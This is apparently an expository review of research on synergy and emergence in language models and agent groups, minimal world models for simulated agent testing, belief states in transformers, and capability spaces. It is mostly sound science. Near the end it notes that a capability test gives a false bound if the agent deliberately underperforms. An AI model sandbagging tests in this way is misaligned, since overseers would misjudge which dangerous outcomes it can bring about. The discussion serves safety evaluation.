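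Other choices could hide synergy. Pairwise scores miss information that only three or more heads carry together. Reducing each output to its length also discards its direction, so two opposite vectors look identical. The researchers acknowledge this simplification and note that they left out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of a model's parameters and may store factual knowledge. They studied small open models and tested the effect of training only during fine-tuning, which follows a model's main training.

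Another team found related evidence, though for a different kind of synergy. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) decomposed the information that an image and a question carry about a model's answer. They used Bertschinger's measure, which gives the two-bit copy no synergy. Across 26 models, those with more synergy tended to be more accurate. The rank correlations were about 0.75 on two benchmarks but only 0.36 and 0.43 on the other two, where accuracy seemed to depend more on knowledge learned from text. Synergy peaked in the middle-to-late layers but rose sharply again at the final layer, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found mostly redundancy.

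The evidence supports a learned difference between middle and outer layers and shows that the heads the method selects are useful for mathematics. It does not yet support the study's broader suggestion that synergistic processing is "a fundamental property of intelligence".

### A criterion for emergence in AI

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely. The words can refer to interactions between attention heads, a group of agents outperforming its members, or a person and an AI doing better together than either does alone. Without a shared definition, researchers can't compare such claims or properly disagree about them. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to its task.

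Synergy differs from "emergent abilities", a term commonly used for skills that appear suddenly as models get larger. Other researchers have shown that such jumps can be artefacts of how a test is scored. Synergy concerns how information is distributed among parts, so in principle it does not depend on the scoring.

The synergistic-core study, one of the paper's three main examples, doesn't quite meet the criterion. Its Syn→Syn scores describe the information in heads' magnitudes about their own future magnitudes, not about a task outcome. The study links the heads to tasks by adding noise and retraining. Those experiments show that the selected heads matter, but they don't measure synergy about the answers.

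### Ten agents guessing a number

The second example is Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), which uses the tests Rosas and his colleagues developed, though Rosas is not an author. Ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

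Identical agents can get stuck in this game. If the target is 60 and all ten guess 5, the sum is 50. If they all then raise their guess to 7, the sum is 70, and if they all go back to 5, it is 50 again. They can reach 60 if half stay at 5 while the others move to 7. Agents therefore need to behave differently from one another while pursuing the same goal.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the "plain" condition, agents received only the rules. In the "persona" condition, each agent also received a character with an occupation, personality and values. In the "theory of mind" condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The macroscopic variable V was the group's error, the difference between the sum and the target.

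| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ above zero, after corrections | yes (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | yes (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | yes (p = 0.02) |
| Three agents together predict the group's next error | no | no | yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| Three agents predict it better than the best pair | slightly (p = 0.026) | no | no |

A pairwise test of synergy was also positive in all three conditions. The prompts changed how groups coordinated but did not clearly make them better at the game, since success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

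The evidence for emergence is also clearer in the pooled results than in any one group. When Riedl compared each group's Ψ with shuffled versions of its data, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet the combined p-value across all groups was below 10⁻¹⁶. This can happen if most groups show a small effect in the same direction. It could also happen if the shuffled data differ from real games in some way other than coordination, so Riedl also removed time trends and corrected for estimation bias. Ψ remained positive after those steps, though only narrowly in the theory-of-mind condition.

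Unlike Ψ, the pairwise test depends on a redundancy rule, as does the synergistic-core study. Riedl used Williams and Beer's rule, then repeated the analysis with MMI. A rule that overstates redundancy also overstates synergy, so Riedl is wrong to argue that MMI makes synergy estimates more conservative because it overstates redundancy. Riedl also compares the results with time-shifted data, which offers some protection against mistaking each agent's habits for interaction.

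The link between synergy and success is weak. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that groups need redundancy to stay aligned on a goal and synergy to divide the work. A separate analysis estimated how much the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by raising synergy, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Riedl notes that all the results come from a single game, and that cause and effect are hard to separate because synergy and redundancy develop alongside performance. Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, also showed emergence on both tests, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop oscillating.

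### People working with an AI

The third example reanalyses a study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann in which people answered questions alone and with an AI. Riedl and Rosas try to show that synergy is present by ruling out the other atoms. They argue that on questions the AI can't solve alone, it carries almost no information about the outcome, so neither its unique information nor redundancy can explain any improvement. People still did better on these questions with the AI than without it. Their ability to work with the AI was also statistically distinct from their ability to work alone, which Riedl and Rosas take as evidence against a purely human explanation.

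This argument has a gap. If the AI variable records only whether the AI solves a question alone, it has the same value for all of these questions, so it carries no information, synergistic or otherwise. If the variable instead covers everything the AI writes, the AI's messages could carry information about whether the person succeeds even when the AI can't solve the question alone. For example, a hint could help everyone who reads it. Riedl and Rosas add that the original study calculated a formal PID and found positive synergy, which is more direct evidence than the argument by elimination.

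### Two predictions

Riedl and Rosas offer five conjectures. One concerns *grokking*, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and, much later, suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. They suggest that the network then moves from redundant to synergistic representations. Synergistic patterns are hard to learn early because, as with XOR, no single input is informative, so small changes to individual weights bring little improvement. If they are right, the O-information of the network's internal activity will change from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and penalising this change will delay the jump. A smooth drift in O-information that follows training accuracy would refute the conjecture. Since O-information measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, researchers would also need to check that the change came from rising synergy rather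 than falling redundancy.

Another conjecture is that reasoning about other minds increases synergy at every scale. It predicts that prompts requiring such reasoning will raise synergy in a language model's core but not in its outer layers. If synergy in the core doesn't rise, the conjecture is false. The proposed measure, the synergy–redundancy rank, is a poor choice because core heads rank high by definition and a rank can't show an increase across the whole model. Raw synergy values would work better. The conjecture also relies on a generous reading of the number-guessing game. Riedl and Rosas write that the theory-of-mind prompt moved groups towards synergy, but Riedl's paper describes the resulting collective state as "robust but informationally redundant".

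### Does emergence in AI always require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas tell critics who prefer simpler measures, such as mutual information or the O-information, that these are useful but can't separate synergy from redundancy, so researchers still need PID's vocabulary to say what they have measured. Other frameworks describe the network of interactions or look for good coarse descriptions, and they think PID complements these by identifying the type of information involved. Some readers may also object that attention heads, teams of agents and human–AI pairs are different phenomena. Riedl and Rosas accept that the mechanisms differ and say that the success or failure of their conjectures will show whether the comparison is more than an analogy.

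The first reply has a drawback. Riedl and Rosas present their criterion as precise and falsifiable, but they also say that PID can serve as a conceptual guide where nobody can calculate it. Used only as a guide, PID can help organise a debate but may not settle it. Even where researchers can do the calculation, the result can depend on which redundancy rule they use, and the criterion doesn't specify one. Riedl and Rosas's guidelines recommend testing a second rule, which can reveal disagreements but doesn't resolve them.

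The criterion also fits poorly with Rosas's pluralism. His other account treats a self-contained level as emergent even without synergy, whereas the 2026 criterion would not. The two positions are compatible if the criterion applies only to claims that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. Most of the paper's examples are such claims, and its reply to other frameworks refers specifically to "emergence-as-irreducibility". As a general rule for using the word "emergence", however, the criterion is narrower than Rosas's own work.

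## What must a test environment, or a capable agent, represent about the world?

Developers can test an AI agent in a simulated world before they let it act in the real one. The agent has to behave in the simulation as it would in the real world, but simulations accurate enough for this take a lot of computation, which limits how much testing developers can do. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how far a designer can simplify the simulation without the agent being able to notice.

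The title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer feeds plausible sensations to a brain in a vat, and the brain can't tell that it has no body. An AI agent is in a similar position because it has access only to its actions and their outcomes. If two worlds give the same outcome probabilities for every sequence of actions, no agent, however capable, can tell them apart. A simulation for testing a simple robot can therefore leave out quantum effects and places the robot will never reach. Designers can choose whichever of the indistinguishable worlds best suits their purpose.

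### Interfaces, world models and transducers

An *interface* is the set of outcome probabilities for every sequence of actions. It describes what the agent would experience but not what produces it. The theory assumes that future actions can't affect past outcomes.

A *world model* is a mechanism that reproduces an interface. Its state at each step, together with the current action, contains everything from the past that matters to the current outcome.

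A *transducer* is a world model that runs one step at a time. Given its current state s and an action a, it produces an outcome y and a next state s′ with probability κ(y, s′ | a, s), which doesn't depend on anything earlier. Transducers include the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an environment that an agent can't fully see. Every interface has at least one transducer, because the state can be the entire history of actions and outcomes. Because that model stores everything, the practical problem is to shrink it.

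### The smallest model

*Bisimulation* is one way to shrink a transducer. It can merge two states if, for every action, they have the same outcome probabilities and the same chances of moving to each merged group. This leaves the interface unchanged, but the result may not be the smallest possible model.

Suppose a screen shows two random bits. The agent presses one of two buttons, a lamp lights if the matching bit is 1, and the screen shows a new random pair. A transducer has to remember the current pair, so it has four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. No two of them behave alike, so none can merge. However, each state affects the future only through the lamp's chance of lighting for each button, which is (0,0) for state 00, (0,1) for 01, (1,0) for 10 and (1,1) for 11. Since

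(0,0) = (0,1) + (1,0) − (1,1),

a model can drop state 00 and use a "mixture" of the other three in its place, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. The weights add up to 1, as probabilities do, but one of them is negative.

Two theorems cover such cases, and both assume a finite number of states, n. Let d be the number of states whose patterns of behaviour are linearly independent, meaning that none can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. By Theorem 1, if d = n, no transducer with fewer states can generate the interface. By Theorem 2, if d is less than n and the designer allows negative weights, a linear transformation always produces a smaller model. In the lamp example, d is 3, but three states are not enough for an ordinary transducer, because a mixture with positive weights can't give a zero chance for both buttons unless every state in it does, and the same holds for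 the other three pairs. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest ordinary transducer, though efficient ones exist for the version with negative weights.

The smaller model still gives valid probabilities for outcomes, so a tester can calculate how likely the lamp is to light. But nobody can sample a sequence of states that have negative probabilities, so the tester has no simulated history of the world to inspect.

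### What an agent could learn

Suppose an object is on the left or the right with equal odds and stays there, and a sensor reports the correct side 80% of the time. After one reading of L, the probability that the object is on the left is 0.8. After L-R-L, the calculation is

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 for left, and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 for right,

so the probability of left is 0.128 / 0.160 = 0.8 again. This probability is the observer's *belief state*. The two histories give the same belief and the same predictions, so a model can treat them as one.

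The *ε-transducer* merges histories into one state if they imply the same outcome probabilities under every possible sequence of future actions. Without actions, it is the ε-machine from Rosas's work on self-contained levels. Theorem 3 concerns *predictive* world models, whose states contain no information about future outcomes beyond what the agent's own history provides. Merging the equivalent states of any such model gives the ε-transducer, which is therefore the smallest predictive model. It contains everything about future outcomes that an agent could learn through the interface. Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield proved a version of this minimality result in 2015, and Rosas and his co-authors added the link to bisimulation.

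The smallest predictive model can still be enormous. A simulator of the sensor world needs only two states, left and right, but an observer's belief about the current state depends on how many more Ls than Rs have appeared. Each extra L multiplies the odds of left by four, so the belief in left rises from 0.8 to 0.94, then 0.98, and so on without end. The ε-transducer needs a separate state for each of these values.

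### Tracing a bad outcome

If a test ends badly, developers will want to know what led to it. A *reversible* transducer can run backwards from the final state and still reproduce the interface. By Theorem 4, this works exactly when the next state and the action just before it give as much information about the previous state as the next state and the whole sequence of actions do.

For example, suppose each action either flips a switch or leaves it alone. The new position and the action determine the old position, so the model is reversible. Now suppose each action sets the switch up, sets it down or randomises it. The condition then fails, because after a randomising action the new position carries no information about the old one, but an earlier "up" action would.

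Theorem 5 offers a partial substitute for reversing a model when the model is not reversible. It gives a formula for the joint probabilities of the world's first and latest states, given everything the agent did and observed. Summing these probabilities over the first state gives a belief about the present, and summing over the latest state gives a belief about the start. Developers could use the belief about the start to identify dangerous starting conditions. Unlike beliefs about the present, beliefs about the start may not reproduce the interface, so they can't always serve as a simulator.

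Rosas and his co-authors conclude that designers face a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, and that no single model is best for every purpose. The lamp and sensor examples support this, although none of the theorems measures interpretability. It is reasonable to think that a model with negative probabilities is harder to interpret, but the paper does not prove it.

### From exact theory to practical tests

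All five theorems concern exact reproduction of an interface. Real simulations contain errors that a capable agent might notice, so the guarantee that no agent can tell the difference does not apply to them. Rosas and his co-authors leave approximate models to future work, and the paper has no experiments on AI agents.

Two follow-up papers address the size of these models. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025, with Rosas as last author) splits one large transducer into smaller connected ones. In a 10-by-10 grid world, for instance, one module can track an agent's horizontal position and another its vertical position, so two modules with 10 states each replace one model with 100. The paper provides tests for finding such divisions, but only for networks in which outputs never influence later inputs, and an agent that reacts to what it sees creates that influence.

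*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, again including Rosas, 2026) considers a designer who knows how the agent will behave. In its example, one action randomises a hidden bit, another holds it fixed, and both give a noisy reading of it. An agent that could hold the bit forever would need infinitely many beliefs, as in the sensor example. But the paper's controller always randomises the bit after one or two holds, so only finitely many beliefs arise. A model with only those beliefs is exact for this controller but may be wrong for one that holds the bit longer, so a designer who wants to test unfamiliar agents still needs the full model. The example also matters for interpreting trained networks, because a compact internal model may describe only the situations that the agent's own behaviour produces.

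### Can beliefs and desires be derived?

In a 2026 forum post, Rosas argues that the everyday picture of an agent as something with beliefs and desires follows from known results about optimal behaviour. He starts with a POMDP and a reward. The problem, which is stated without reference to beliefs, is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible, where a policy is a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into the next action.

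A classic result, which Rosas calls the inference-control separation principle, says that one can build an optimal policy from two modules. The inference module keeps a belief state b and updates it after each action a and observation y:

b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ p(y, s′ | a, s) b(s).

The control module chooses an action using only that belief. This works because the belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. The agent can always see its own belief, so a problem with a hidden state becomes one with a visible state. Only the control module uses the reward, and Rosas identifies the two modules with beliefs and desires.

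Suppose the object in the sensor example is a prize behind one of two doors, worth 10 points, and the agent believes with probability 0.8 that it is behind the left door. If opening the wrong door loses 10 points, opening the left door is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average. If opening the wrong door loses 100 points, opening the left door is worth −12 points on average, and the agent would do better to take another reading first. Changing the reward changes the best action but not how the agent calculates its belief. The agent's best guess is "left" in both cases, so it needs the probability to choose between opening the door and taking another reading.

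Rosas acknowledges that the argument assumes a reward. It therefore explains why desires can be separate from beliefs but not where desires come from. A commenter made the related complaint that people can change what they find rewarding and that the account of desire is incomplete.

The same commenter suggested that an agent could skip beliefs and work directly from its history. Rosas agreed, but replied that the principle establishes only that one optimal design uses beliefs. A network trained end to end on reward need not have that design. A third objection was that beliefs about things that will never matter to the agent waste computation. Rosas called this "absolutely right" and said that estimating only the task-relevant parts of the environment would be more efficient. This weakens the separation, because the reward then helps determine what the agent needs to represent. Rosas also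 accepts that the separation can fail when agents have limited computing power, hold a wrong model of the world or interact with other agents.

The principle shows that beliefs are sufficient for optimal behaviour, but not what is necessary. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) shows what an agent's memory must distinguish, without assuming that agents use Bayesian beliefs. Suppose two buildings have identical junctions, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other, and nobody tells the agent which building it is in. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories at the junction. For each building, let η be the agent's shortfall from the best possible score, divided by the expected loss from always turning the wrong way at the junction. The distributions of memory in the two buildings must then differ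 by at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both shortfalls are a tenth of that loss, the difference is at least 0.8. The theorem only requires the agent to remember distinctions that change what it should do.

Agents that can pursue many goals have to represent more about the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proved that if an agent is nearly optimal across a wide enough range of goals, one can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe their whole environment. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not how the agent uses it. Rosas was not involved in these papers.

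### Belief states inside neural networks

Shai, Marzen and colleagues first found belief states in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their 2024 paper, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, which Rosas did not co-author, describes a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal there. A linear projection of the network's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, closely reproduced this fractal.

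Adam Shai of the research group Simplex led the follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), on which Rosas is the fifth of nine authors. The team combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream of tokens. A network that tracked every combination would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked the processes separately would need 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. The main network had 120 dimensions, too few to track every combination, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

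The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which ties the beliefs about the five processes together and makes tracking them separately less accurate. The networks still began with about 10 dimensions, and when the noise was high enough, they expanded later in training. This suggests that transformers tend to split the world into parts even when doing so makes their predictions worse for a while.

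In *Beliefs in Feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, including Rosas, extended this to agents that react to one another. Their transformers kept a separate belief about each simulated agent. In one experiment, they replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief it would have had after a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new belief, which is evidence that the network uses these representations. The method did not work for every process they tried.

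They also found that a coarser description is not always simpler, because hiding one agent's actions can make the other's behaviour harder to predict. In their example, an ideal observer needs 8 dimensions to track both agents separately but about 22 when one agent's actions are hidden, because its beliefs about them no longer separate. Trained networks needed 16 dimensions on average in the first case and 27 in the second.

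The paper proves that any joint process of two variables can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, whether or not two agents produced it. Finding two separate beliefs in a network trained on unfamiliar data would therefore not prove that the data came from two agents. The paper's experiments avoid this problem because the researchers built the agents themselves. However, the experiments cover only small transformers and synthetic data.

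Being able to read a belief from a network's activity is also weak evidence by itself. For this reason, *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) compares trained transformers with untrained ones and tests whether changing a supposed internal state has the predicted effect.

Evidence from reinforcement learning supports the objection about waste. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), a study Rosas was not involved in, Lambrechts trained networks to estimate the value of actions. As training progressed, the networks' internal states carried more information about beliefs relevant to the task and less about irrelevant ones. This is closer to the task-relevant inference that Rosas conceded than to a full belief about the world.

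### Capability as a set of achievable outcomes

In recent writing, Rosas also uses rewards to measure what an agent can do. At RLC's *Finding the Frame*, a workshop on the foundations of reinforcement learning in Montréal in August 2026, Rosas came across work by Roy Fox. Fox defines an agent's *capability space* as the set of all probability distributions over the environment's future that the agent can bring about. In *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, Rosas shows that task scores can describe the same set.

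Let C be the capability space and let u be a utility function, which gives a score to each possible course of events. The agent's best expected score is

h(u) = max over p in C of E_p[u].

h is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of a function that is zero inside C and infinite outside it. Knowing h for every u is enough to recover C. The result requires that the agent can choose freely among its policies, produce any mixture of the distributions it can achieve, and reach the limit of any sequence of them. These utilities are tests and need not reflect what the agent wants.

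Suppose an agent can set a coin's chance of heads anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. Its best expected score is 0.7 on a test that awards one point for heads, and 0.8 on a test that awards one point for tails. The first score implies that the chance of heads can't exceed 0.7 and the second that it can't fall below 0.2, so together they give the exact range.

With more than two outcomes, a finite set of tests usually gives only an outer bound on the capability space. Each test rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary, so finitely many tests leave a shape with flat sides. If the capability space is curved, or has more sides than the tests cover, this shape includes distributions that the agent can't achieve. For finite environments with known transition probabilities, the capability space has finitely many flat sides, so a finite set of well-chosen tests can recover it.

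An outer bound is still useful for safety, because if it excludes a dangerous outcome, the agent can't bring that outcome about. This holds only if each test finds the agent's best possible score. If the agent in the coin example scored just 0.5 on the heads test, because it was poorly prompted or deliberately underperformed, a tester would wrongly conclude that it couldn't push the chance of heads to 0.7.

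The assumption about mixtures also matters, and Rosas agreed with a commenter that it is "not trivial at all". An agent that could set the chance of heads only to 0.2 or 0.7, and could not randomise between them, would get the same two scores as the original agent. No test of expected utility could distinguish them, although only the original agent can produce a fair coin.
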